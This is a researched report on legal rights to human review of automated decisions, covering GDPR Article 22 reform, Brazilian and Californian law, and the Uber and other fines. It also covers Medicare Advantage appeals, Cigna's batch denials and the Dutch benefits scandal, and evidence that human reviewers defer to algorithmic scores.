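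The contract test would have changed more. Under the Commission's proposal, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The proposal still required an organisation to use the less intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. A bank would therefore have to compare its lending program with other programs, but no longer with its loan officers.

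Supporters can point out that a human could, in theory, take almost any decision, so the exception would almost never apply if that possibility were enough to defeat necessity. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls this clarification the most useful part of the Commission's changes to Article 22, and sees the Omnibus as a needed response to regulators who read the GDPR too broadly. EDRi fears that automation would become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention would become a formality. It also expects the package as a whole to benefit organisations with large data operations more than the small companies it is meant to help.

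Reading "necessary" to rule out automation whenever a human could in theory decide is too strict, since it would block a program that serves applicants well. But lawmakers can fix this without ignoring the human alternative altogether. They could ask whether people can do the work in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, and whether the program decides at least as accurately as they do. The second condition would tie the exception to safety, but neither the Commission's proposal nor the May draft's explanation of the contract test contains it.

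The Commission denies that it is lowering protection. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, said in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). That is hard to reconcile with the proposed change to the contract test, which would remove a question that organisations now have to answer.

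### The Council's drafts and Parliament

The first Council compromise appeared in February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to the structure of Article 22 seemed to be gone, and on 17 March EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) described the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present". Readers of both papers could easily conclude that the issue was closed.

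By May it was at least partly open again. Recital 38 in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft of 21 May, restores the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. But the recital also allows an organisation to rely on the contract exception even if a human could take the decision. Barczentewicz reads the draft the same way, with the article's traditional opening wording restored and the clarification about contracts remaining only in the preamble.

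A recital cannot override an article, but it can influence how judges read one. In SCHUFA, the CJEU relied on recital 71 when deciding what counts as a decision. If recital 38 became law, a bank would cite it whenever a regulator objected that loan officers were available. Its applicants would answer that the word "necessary" in the article had not changed. The likely result is another long dispute, even though the amendment is meant to provide legal certainty.

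Barczentewicz complains that the May draft also strengthens the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, by having it specify criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. The change is smaller than it looks, because Article 70 of the GDPR already requires the Board to issue guidelines on that subject. Still, a vague contract test does leave more for regulators to decide.

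A fourth compromise, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026) explains, went to member states in June. An agreement was expected at the end of that month but fell through when Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the trade association AAVIT. Ambassadors considered another version on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes first, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

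The May draft shows where the Council was heading on Article 22, but the text went through several more rounds after that, so the mandate's wording may differ. Rijo's and Rudl's reports on the mandate lead with other matters, mainly cookies and the training of AI on personal data. The mandate's wording is in Council document 14756/26, which marks every change to the Commission's proposal.

The European Parliament has no position yet. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects a common position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text only after that. Until they finish, the 2016 version of Article 22 remains the law, and a bank that already relies on the Commission's reading of "necessary" risks a regulator or court disagreeing.

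### Brazil's review without a person

Brazil kept the right to a review but dropped the requirement that a person conduct it. Its general data protection law, the *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (2018), originally let people request a review "by a natural person" of decisions based solely on automated processing that affected their interests. An emergency presidential decree deleted the words "by a natural person" in December 2018, before the law took effect. When Congress turned the decree into ordinary legislation in 2019, it added a paragraph to restore human review for at least some organisations, with the national data protection authority setting the details according to their size and the amount of data they handled. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph, and the veto stood.

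The government argued that requiring human review of every automated decision would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable and would reduce the supply of credit. Congress's paragraph partly met this objection, because it would have let the authority exempt small companies. The veto removed the requirement even for the largest banks, which could most easily have paid for human review.

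People in Brazil can still request a review, but the law does not require the reviewer to be a person, or even a different program. They can also ask for clear information about the criteria behind the decision, except for trade secrets. If a company withholds information for that reason, the authority may audit the system for discrimination.

The value of such a review depends on what went wrong. If a bank refused a loan because of a debt the applicant had already paid off, she can send proof of payment, the bank can correct the record, and the same program may then approve her. An automated review fixes this kind of error quickly and cheaply. If the program itself is at fault, for example because it treats a career break as a sign of unreliability, running it again on the same file will produce the same refusal. A separate system that reads her explanation might do better. Brazilian law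 permits that kind of review but doesn't require it, so a company that only wants to save money can rerun the original program.

### California's exceptions

From January 2027, California's privacy regulations require businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions, with three exceptions. One applies to a business that lets people appeal to a human reviewer who understands the program's output, considers what the person submits and has the authority to change the decision. The business can then run one process for everybody and pay for a human only when someone appeals, whereas an opt-out would require it to keep a second process ready. But an applicant who distrusts the program cannot avoid it and can only appeal after the decision.

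The other two exceptions apply even if the business offers no appeal to a human. One covers decisions to admit a student or hire a worker, if the business uses the program solely to assess the person's ability to study or do the job. The other covers programs that the business uses solely to allocate work or set pay. Both require that the program works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

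California's exception applies only if the program works for the business's purpose. Article 22(2) of the GDPR and the British rules include no such performance condition in their permissions. California's condition is still modest, because a program can meet it without making fewer errors than a recruiter, and the exception itself does not prescribe a test or a threshold. An employer may be satisfied with a program that finds 40 good workers among 2,000 applicants even if it wrongly rejects 100 others who were just as good.

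If the warehouse company uses its program only to judge who can do the job, this exception means it does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal to the experienced forklift driver whose CV the program misread. The driver could argue that a program that cannot read a CV does not work, but would first have to learn that it had misread theirs. The company must still give notice that it uses the program, and the driver can ask how the program reached its result. A courier who gets fewer jobs from a scheduling program faces the same obstacle under the exception for allocating work.

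## How people have used the right and what they gained

Article 22 has applied since 2018. The largest penalty for breaking it came on 17 August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers between 2018 and 2022. The fine followed complaints from drivers who had lost their accounts.

### The Uber fine

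Uber's systems tracked how people drove and how passengers rated them. The software suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them, according to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Low ratings also led to suspension, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while suspended.

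These decisions involved a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which worked with the AP on the case. The AP therefore did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough, which made the case simpler than the Amsterdam court cases of 2023. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation, which breaches a separate article of the GDPR.

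The case began in France, where Brahim Ben Ali drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019, sometimes for 60 to 70 hours a week. He could not understand why other drivers earned more. According to Swissinfo's *'I'll be AI's worst nightmare'*, he asked Uber for all the data it held and received only part of it, or nothing. In 2019, after he and his union organised protests across France, Uber disconnected his account without explanation. He suspected that an algorithm had made the decision but could not prove it.

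Three organisations turned suspicions like his into a legal case. Ben Ali's union worked with PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers get their data from companies. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, then took the complaints of 171 drivers to the CNIL. The LDH complained in *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024) that Uber had made the drivers' data very hard to get and interpret. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so under EU rules the AP took over the investigation.

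The decision on automated deactivation came about six years after the CNIL received the complaint. The CNIL says it received it in 2020, while PersonalData.IO's *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) dates the complaint to 2019. The AP began investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record-breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. It dealt with other parts of the complaint first, fining Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States without adequate protection.

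Uber disputes the facts as well as the amount. It says that suspensions were usually brief, that a human reviewed every permanent account closure for suspected fraud, and that permanent removal for low ratings was not automated. The AP concluded that removal for low ratings was automated, so the appeal may depend on whether Uber can show that an employee looked at those accounts. *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement that the AP was examining "historic policies that were discontinued years ago".

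Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine is about €6.5 million per driver on that count, but the 126 cover only one year and one reason for removal, and exclude everyone whom the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. The AP has not published a total, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes, so outsiders cannot tell how many drivers lost work or for how long.

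Uber's size explains the amount of the fine better than the number of drivers does. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the cap was roughly €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed a little under half of that.

Uber may never pay the full sum. It has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced, according to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land.

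Under the European Commission's proposed contract test, Uber could also have argued in its defence that its contracts with drivers made automated deactivation necessary.

### What the drivers received

The fine goes to the Dutch state, so the drivers receive none of it. A driver who normally earned €500 a week and lost three weeks of work to a false fraud warning is still €1,500 short. To get compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, people have to bring a separate claim and show that the breach caused their loss. In August 2026, seven years after Ben Ali lost access, PersonalData.IO founder Paul-Olivier Dehaye told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action for the drivers.

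Two other drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, got further by going to court themselves, with the support of a union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for workers' data rights. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to dismiss them. Uber sent more information about its human review, which the court had already judged symbolic, but still withheld the software's logic, saying it was a trade secret.

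In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber had disobeyed the order and owed the two drivers €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The judge refused to cap the payments. An EU agency's record of the case, Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), gives the same figures. The court imposed the penalty because Uber withheld an explanation, not because it had dismissed the drivers, so the amount does not indicate what a wrongly dismissed driver would receive. The case does show that drivers can receive money through a court order with a daily penalty, whereas a regulator's fine is not paid to them.

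Drivers have since challenged Uber's pay system too. In September 2026 the foundation Stichting WIE International brought a collective action under Dutch law, mainly for drivers in Britain and the Netherlands. It alleges that an algorithm sets pay and allocates work through solely automated decisions (MLex, *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers*, 2026) and that the system has pushed down earnings (Booth, *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations, which are separate from the deactivation case.

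Current drivers may have gained more than the people who complained. The AP says Uber has stopped the violations, and Uber says it now offers human reviews and a chance to appeal. Uber says it made the change years before the fine, so the fine did not cause it. The complaint and investigation may have prompted it, but Uber has not said why it changed its policies.

### Fines over credit and delivery work

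Most other fines connected with automated decisions are far smaller. In May 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 for not properly answering a customer who asked why its software had refused them a credit card. The customer had a good credit history and a high income, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines.

The Hamburg authority fined a finance company €492,000 on 30 September 2025 in a similar case. The company's software had refused applicants with good credit scores, and nobody at the company had looked at the applications. When applicants asked for reasons, they received stock phrases, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

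Both companies got into trouble over what they told customers after refusing them. Even a bank that may lawfully automate a credit decision owes the customer an explanation. Without one, the customer cannot usefully contest the decision. A customer who knows only that "internal criteria" led to the refusal cannot tell whether to send a payslip, correct an old address or give up.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has concentrated on food delivery. In June 2021 it fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho's software scored its riders, and the scores affected who got the better shifts. The company had no procedure for riders to reach a human, give their side or contest a decision. A month later the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million, partly because it had not explained how its software allocated work.

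The Garante fined Foodinho again in November 2024, this time €5 million. It had opened the investigation after a rider died in a road accident in Florence in 2022 and the company's system automatically messaged him that it had deactivated his account. The Garante ordered the company to change these messages and have trained staff check automated decisions. The Italian fines also punished other breaches, such as how the companies tracked riders, so only part of each fine relates to Article 22.

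| Date | Authority | Organisation | Fine | Main complaint about automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Italy | Foodinho (Glovo) | €2.6 million | Scores affected access to work, and riders could not reach a human |
| July 2021 | Italy | Deliveroo Italy | €2.5 million | Riders did not know how the software allocated work |
| May 2023 | Berlin | Deutsche Kreditbank | €300,000 | No proper explanation of a refused credit card |
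| November 2024 | Italy | Foodinho (Glovo) | €5 million | Automated deactivation without adequate human checks |
| September 2025 | Hamburg | A finance company | €492,000 | Stock replies to applicants whom software had refused |
| August 2026 | Netherlands | Uber | €824,990,000 | Software alone suspended and removed drivers |

Some cases end in a ruling or an order instead of a fine, and PPC Land lists three examples. Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025, and a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it had calculated individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. An order can help the people affected more than a fine, because it changes what the company must do.

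### How many cases there are

The EU publishes no count of Article 22 cases. In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compiled one of the fullest collections, with more than 70 court judgments, regulators' decisions and official guidelines on automated decisions. Even if each item were a separate case, that would be fewer than twenty a year across Europe, while lenders and platforms were making automated decisions every day.

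Databases of fines do not give a reliable count either. Enforcement Tracker listed more than 3,000 GDPR fines when it recorded the Hamburg decision, but its entry for that fine, *ETid 2892*, lists the articles involved as "Unknown", so a search for Article 22 would miss it. Cases that a company settles by quietly reopening a file leave no public record.

The small number of cases may mean that most organisations follow the rules, or that few people discover a breach. The Uber case suggests that discovery is a large part of the problem, since drivers needed years of requests and help from outside experts to learn how the software worked. Regulators also fine very few of the companies that people complain about. In the Netherlands, only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine, according to EDPB statistics cited by PPC Land.

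EU regulators can also investigate without waiting for a complaint, and they have chosen automated recruitment as the subject of their 2027 joint enforcement action. Under the EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*, national authorities join voluntarily and investigate organisations in their own countries. The EDPB then combines the results, and the authorities decide whether to follow up. This method suits recruitment because an applicant whose CV a program misread gets the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants and has no reason to complain, but an inspector can ask the company for its rejection records. Past joint actions have led to published reports, so the public may learn more about how employers use these programs from the 2027 action than from individual complaints.

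### How many people ask for a review

Regulators and courts deal with a few cases over many years, so for most people the right matters only if they can ask the organisation itself to review its decision. Europe has almost no data on these requests. The GDPR does not require a bank, for example, to publish how many customers ask for human intervention or how many succeed. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of the right in a survey that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) published in April 2026.

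The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, which is the American public health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over. Medicare Advantage plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

In 2024 the insurers fully or partly refused about 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation that analyses the insurers' reports to the government. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed their decision in 80.7% of those appeals. The rates were similar in 2022, at 9.9% and 83.2%.

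Patients and doctors filed about 470,000 appeals in 2024, and about 380,000 succeeded. They did not appeal more than 3.6 million other refusals. A successful appeal can get a patient a scan, an operation or another week of nursing care.

These figures provide little direct evidence about software. Federal rules require a doctor or another suitable health professional to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it, and a different doctor must handle the appeal. Some insurers use algorithms to prepare the first decision, but KFF's data do not separate those decisions from the rest. So the figures show how people use review on request when a refusal matters to their health. A person who is refused a credit card probably has less reason to appeal.

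A Medicare Advantage insurer that rejects an appeal must also send the case to an independent reviewer, without the patient having to ask again. Article 22 has no such rule, so a bank customer in the EU who loses an internal review has to find the regulator or a court without help.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Refusals that are appealed are not typical, so the reversal rate cannot show that insurers wrongly refuse treatment four times out of five. A doctor is more likely to spend an hour on an appeal if the patient clearly qualifies and the treatment is important. If the request was weak, the doctor may accept the refusal and prescribe something else.

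A random sample avoids this problem. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Its doctors and coding experts looked at 250 refused requests, whether or not anyone had appealed. They estimated that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

The 13% error rate and the 81% appeal success rate come from different years and measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is so wide that much of it probably arises because people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal. At the 2024 rates, people appeal 115 of every 1,000 refusals and win about 93. If 13% of refusals were wrong, those wins would account for most of the 130 wrong ones. This estimate treats every successful appeal as proof of an error, which is not quite right.

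An insurer may reverse a refusal because it has new information, such as a test result that the doctor's office left out of the original request and sent with the appeal. In that case the reviewer judged the original file correctly, but the refusal was still wrong for the patient, who needed the treatment all along. Insurers may also reverse a refusal because fighting the appeal would cost more than paying for a cheap treatment.

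A low reversal rate also would not prove that unappealed refusals were right, because some people with good cases are too ill to appeal or don't know how. Finding the error rate requires checking a random sample of all decisions, including approvals. A bank could do this each month with a few hundred loan files, and it would learn things it cannot learn from complaints.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

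A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, relies partly on this kind of statistic. The families of two patients who had died sued in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023 over nH Predict, a program from the company's subsidiary naviHealth that compares patients with earlier ones to predict how long they will need care after leaving hospital. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken a leg and an ankle. The insurer stopped paying for nursing home care after a few weeks of therapy, and the family paid for it until Lokken died in 2023.

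The families allege that UnitedHealth used the program's predictions in place of doctors' judgment and pressed its employees to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length. They also allege that the program has an error rate of 90%, and that the insurer kept using it because it knew that only about 0.2% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies this and says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions but serves as a guide to the care a patient may need.

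The 90% figure comes from the share of appealed refusals that the insurer or a judge reversed. By the families' own numbers, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 refusals and win 18. The other 9,980 might all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. The figures show that patients who appealed usually won, but they are almost no evidence of how accurate the program was for everyone else.

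In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, and excused the families from finishing Medicare's appeals process first. The contract claim can go ahead because UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, and the families say software made them instead. The court has not found that it did. The ruling only lets the claim proceed to the stage where each side must hand over documents, which are likely to contain the evidence about nH Predict.

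A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled, from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. The increase deserves an explanation, but it does not prove that the additional refusals were wrong or that nH Predict caused them, since the insurer may have changed other policies at the same time.

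The claim that survived does not depend on Article 22 or any similar law. The United States has no general right to a human decision-maker, but a company that promises its customers that a doctor will decide can be sued if a program decides instead.

### Who reaches a human

Even where everyone has the same right, some people can reach a person much more easily. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque uses the title phrase to mean the unearned ability to bypass AI and be dealt with personally by a human. For example, a well-connected jobseeker can send a CV straight to a manager, while everyone else's goes through the screening program.

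In one of Lévesque's examples, a parent who dealt with child welfare services says that predictive systems flag poor families for possible mistreatment when they seek mental health care through Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Richer families who pay a private therapist for the same conditions do not appear in the data. Poor families could use a right to human review to contest their scores, but richer families avoid being scored without needing that right.

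Lévesque finds a similar divide on social media, where governments and high-profile users avoid the crude automated moderation that applies to everybody else. Meta's cross-check programme is one example. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, reported in December 2022 that Meta gave posts from selected accounts extra human review before removing them, and left the posts up in the meantime. The programme protected some users from mistaken removals, but Meta chose them largely for their importance to its business. Ordinary users had to appeal after their posts were removed.

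Wealthy people do not always want a human to decide. Lévesque notes that travellers who pay a $100 fee and pass a background check can use automated border control to avoid the queue. They can choose the machine when it is quicker and a person when one is more likely to listen. The opt-out in California's privacy regulations would give everybody some of that choice, with exceptions for hiring and allocating work.

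Lévesque's evidence is a set of examples, which do not measure the size of the divide. Lévesque says that further research must establish who has the privilege, and that it may not always follow class or race. For instance, a lawyer on the way to becoming a partner may have to put up with software that monitors productivity. A stronger test would compare how often richer and poorer people who received the same refusal ask for a review, and how often they win. KFF's totals and the European fines do not allow that comparison.

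There are good reasons, though, to expect a gap between people who have time and legal help and people who don't. An office worker can write to the bank at lunchtime, while a courier loses paid work by spending an hour on the phone. A person whose sister is a lawyer can ask her how to word the request. People without such help depend on organisations, and the French drivers needed a union, a data association and a human rights group before a regulator acted.

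A legal right to appeal is not enough if the company does not provide an appeals process. *USA: Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Rideshare Drivers United, a group representing about 20,000 app-based workers, sued Uber in San Francisco on 20 April 2026. The group alleges that Uber ignores Proposition 22, a California law that requires companies to give drivers an appeals process when they lose their accounts. If this is true, Uber drivers in California who want a human to review the decision have to sue first.

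## What human reviewers do with a machine's output

A human reviewer may leave the program's decision unchanged, sometimes because it was right. But reviewers also approve wrong decisions and occasionally replace correct ones with wrong ones. Much depends on the conditions in which they work.

### Cigna's batches of denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how doctors at the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx. The system marks a bill for denial when the test or treatment is not on Cigna's list of those it accepts for the patient's diagnosis. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so a Cigna doctor signed each denial. Former employees said that doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said.

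Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials by this route in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Cigna's dashboards at the time allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. At that pace, the same denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about ten doctors working for a year. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the work on PxDx, said that reviewing each claim by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors.

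Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and never stops anyone from getting care, because it applies only after treatment. It also rejected the claim that its doctors denied bills without examining them, but did not explain what they examined. HealthLeaders reported that two members later sued Cigna in federal court in California, one over an ultrasound and the other over a vitamin D test.

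Another patient, Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, got three human decisions on one blood test. He received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to pay for the test, which had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The first Cigna doctor signed the denial in the PxDx process. A second upheld it on appeal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient can hardly document a deficiency without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

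The doctors agreed with PxDx, a simple matching program, because Cigna had organised the job so that they had no information they could use to disagree. Nothing in the reporting suggests that they were overly impressed by the program. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it had little reason to worry about what a closer review would reveal.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

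From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used software to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about the reasons for a high score.

An official in that position knows only that the computer has flagged a family as suspicious. If a signature is missing from the file, that looks like the reason for the flag. But the software counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, so the flag often had nothing to do with the paperwork. An official who had seen "not a Dutch citizen" listed as a reason might have objected, or at least discounted the score.

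The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many had to repay a full year's benefit or more over small mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The software was only part of the cause, since the authority also applied a harsh all-or-nothing repayment rule and pursued some families the software had not selected. But human review gave little protection to those it did select, because reviewers started from the suspicion created by the selection and had no way to test it.

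### Automation bias

Reviewers with a full file and enough time still lean towards a program's answer. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that automation bias can make them follow wrong advice and overlook problems when the system gives no alert. In one study of drug prescribing, errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly warned that a drug was unsuitable for the patient.

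That figure appears in the literature review of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), which also reports an experiment on when reviewers should see the advice. The researchers asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from what they described as an AI system. Its assessment matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the assessment first and could confirm or modify it, which is how officials use many real systems. The other group had to judge each case before seeing the assessment.

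In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the wrong assessment were right, against 36.8% of those who saw it first. When both groups then confirmed or modified the assessment, only 43.2% of the first group were right, which was not reliably better than the other group's 34.2%. At least 17 of the 74 people who had judged first gave up a correct answer.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment outright. Most of the others who went wrong chose "medium" probability of guilt, halfway between what the evidence supported and the machine's assessment. A log of overrides would have counted them as disagreeing with the system, although its error had misled them. The experiment used members of the public and an invented AI, so the exact percentages may not carry over to judges or prison staff.

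Deferring also has benefits. In the two cases where the assessment was correct, 63.2% of the people who saw it first got both right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. Someone who uses a reliable program every day learns that agreeing with it is usually right, which leaves them badly prepared to catch its errors.

Language models produce the same effect in trained professionals. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with access to advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors with unaltered advice. The trial was small, but the errors lowered scores even though the doctors knew the model could be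 wrong and were able to check other sources.

### The cost of disagreeing

Accepting a program's output usually takes one click, while rejecting it can take an hour and a conversation with a manager. In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, the legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal (2026) describes this imbalance in two Spanish systems. VioGén estimates the risk that a violent partner or former partner will attack a woman again, and police use its rating to decide how to protect her. RisCanvi estimates the risks that prisoners in Catalonia pose, including reoffending, and its estimates inform decisions on leave and parole.

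A prison official who recommends parole against a high RisCanvi score must justify the decision, and will have to answer for it if the prisoner commits a crime. If the official follows a score that proves wrong, colleagues can attribute the failure to statistics. Martínez Cristóbal argues that officials therefore use the software to protect themselves from blame.

This argument fits RisCanvi better than VioGén. Police officers may raise a VioGén rating but not lower it, and an officer who raises one is less exposed to blame if the woman comes to harm. Fear of blame should therefore make officers raise ratings often, but they rarely do. Workload is a more likely explanation, since specialist units are overstretched and an officer who disagrees with a rating must write an extra report.

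Sometimes the employer pressures reviewers to work faster. Cigna threatened to fire Debby Day, one of its doctors, for working too slowly. Day told ProPublica that colleagues could not do the cases well in four minutes.

### How often officials change the result

Officials in Spain and Poland have rarely departed from the software's output. Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that clerks had to fit people's circumstances into closed answers. The question about a person's main obstacle to finding work, for example, offered 22 options. The program put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58%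 of cases. Poland abolished the system in 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against the legal basis.

| System | What depends on the result | Share of results that officials change |
|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | Police protection for women who report violence | About 5%, upwards only |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Prison leave and parole | 3.2% |
| Profiling of the unemployed, Poland | Access to job-centre help | 0.58% |

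The evidence for the VioGén figure is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas, a Spanish auditing organisation, audited the system from outside because the interior ministry had not accepted its offer of an internal audit, and The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had limited data. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces a 95% figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave The New York Times about the same number in 2024, so the rate may well have stayed near 95%, but no published series shows this.

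Agudo and colleagues take the 3.2% for RisCanvi from a 2021 article by Saura and Aragó. Alongside it, they report that only 18% of the prisoners the system rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The officials probably do not know this, because the system does not display it.

### What a low override rate can show

An override rate sets a limit on how many errors reviewers can have corrected. If a program is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and officials change 32 results, at least 68 errors remain, even if every change was right. To use this limit, an outsider has to know the program's error rate, which is hard to establish for predictions about people.

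The RisCanvi figures don't show whether officials changed the right results. Calling a prisoner high-risk is not a mistake merely because the prisoner does not reoffend, since an 18% chance of a new crime may be several times the average. A 2024 audit that Martínez Cristóbal cites found that the full assessment missed 72% of the prisoners who later committed violent offences, but this does not by itself mean that officials should have changed far more than 3.2% of results. If 50 of every 1,000 prisoners commit a violent offence, the system misses 36 of them, and officials change 32 results, which is nearly as many.

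Reviewers may also have good reason to agree with the machine often. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied Catalonia's system, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient.

Deaths after a low rating, like successful appeals, are not a random sample of decisions, so we can learn little about the error rate from them, though each deserves an investigation. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024, republished from the New York Times) reports that a judicial review examined 98 women killed after a VioGén assessment, and that the system had rated 55 of them as negligible or low risk. Ministry figures come closer to measuring the error rate, with 14% of women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible risk reporting further harm. A woman's protection depends on her rating, and a low one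 does not guarantee safety, so officers have good reason to question it when her account suggests more danger than the form does.

The rate also misses unrecorded disagreement. A police officer filling in the VioGén form can answer a doubtful question in the way that produces the rating the officer thinks is right. An officer who thinks a rating is too high can't lower it, so the case counts as agreement.

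An organisation can test whether its reviewers are examining cases by planting files with known errors among the ordinary ones. If a reviewer approves 19 of 20 planted errors, the review is not working, whatever the override rate. If the reviewer catches 18, a low override rate on the ordinary files suggests that the program makes few errors.

### Experiments with discriminatory advice

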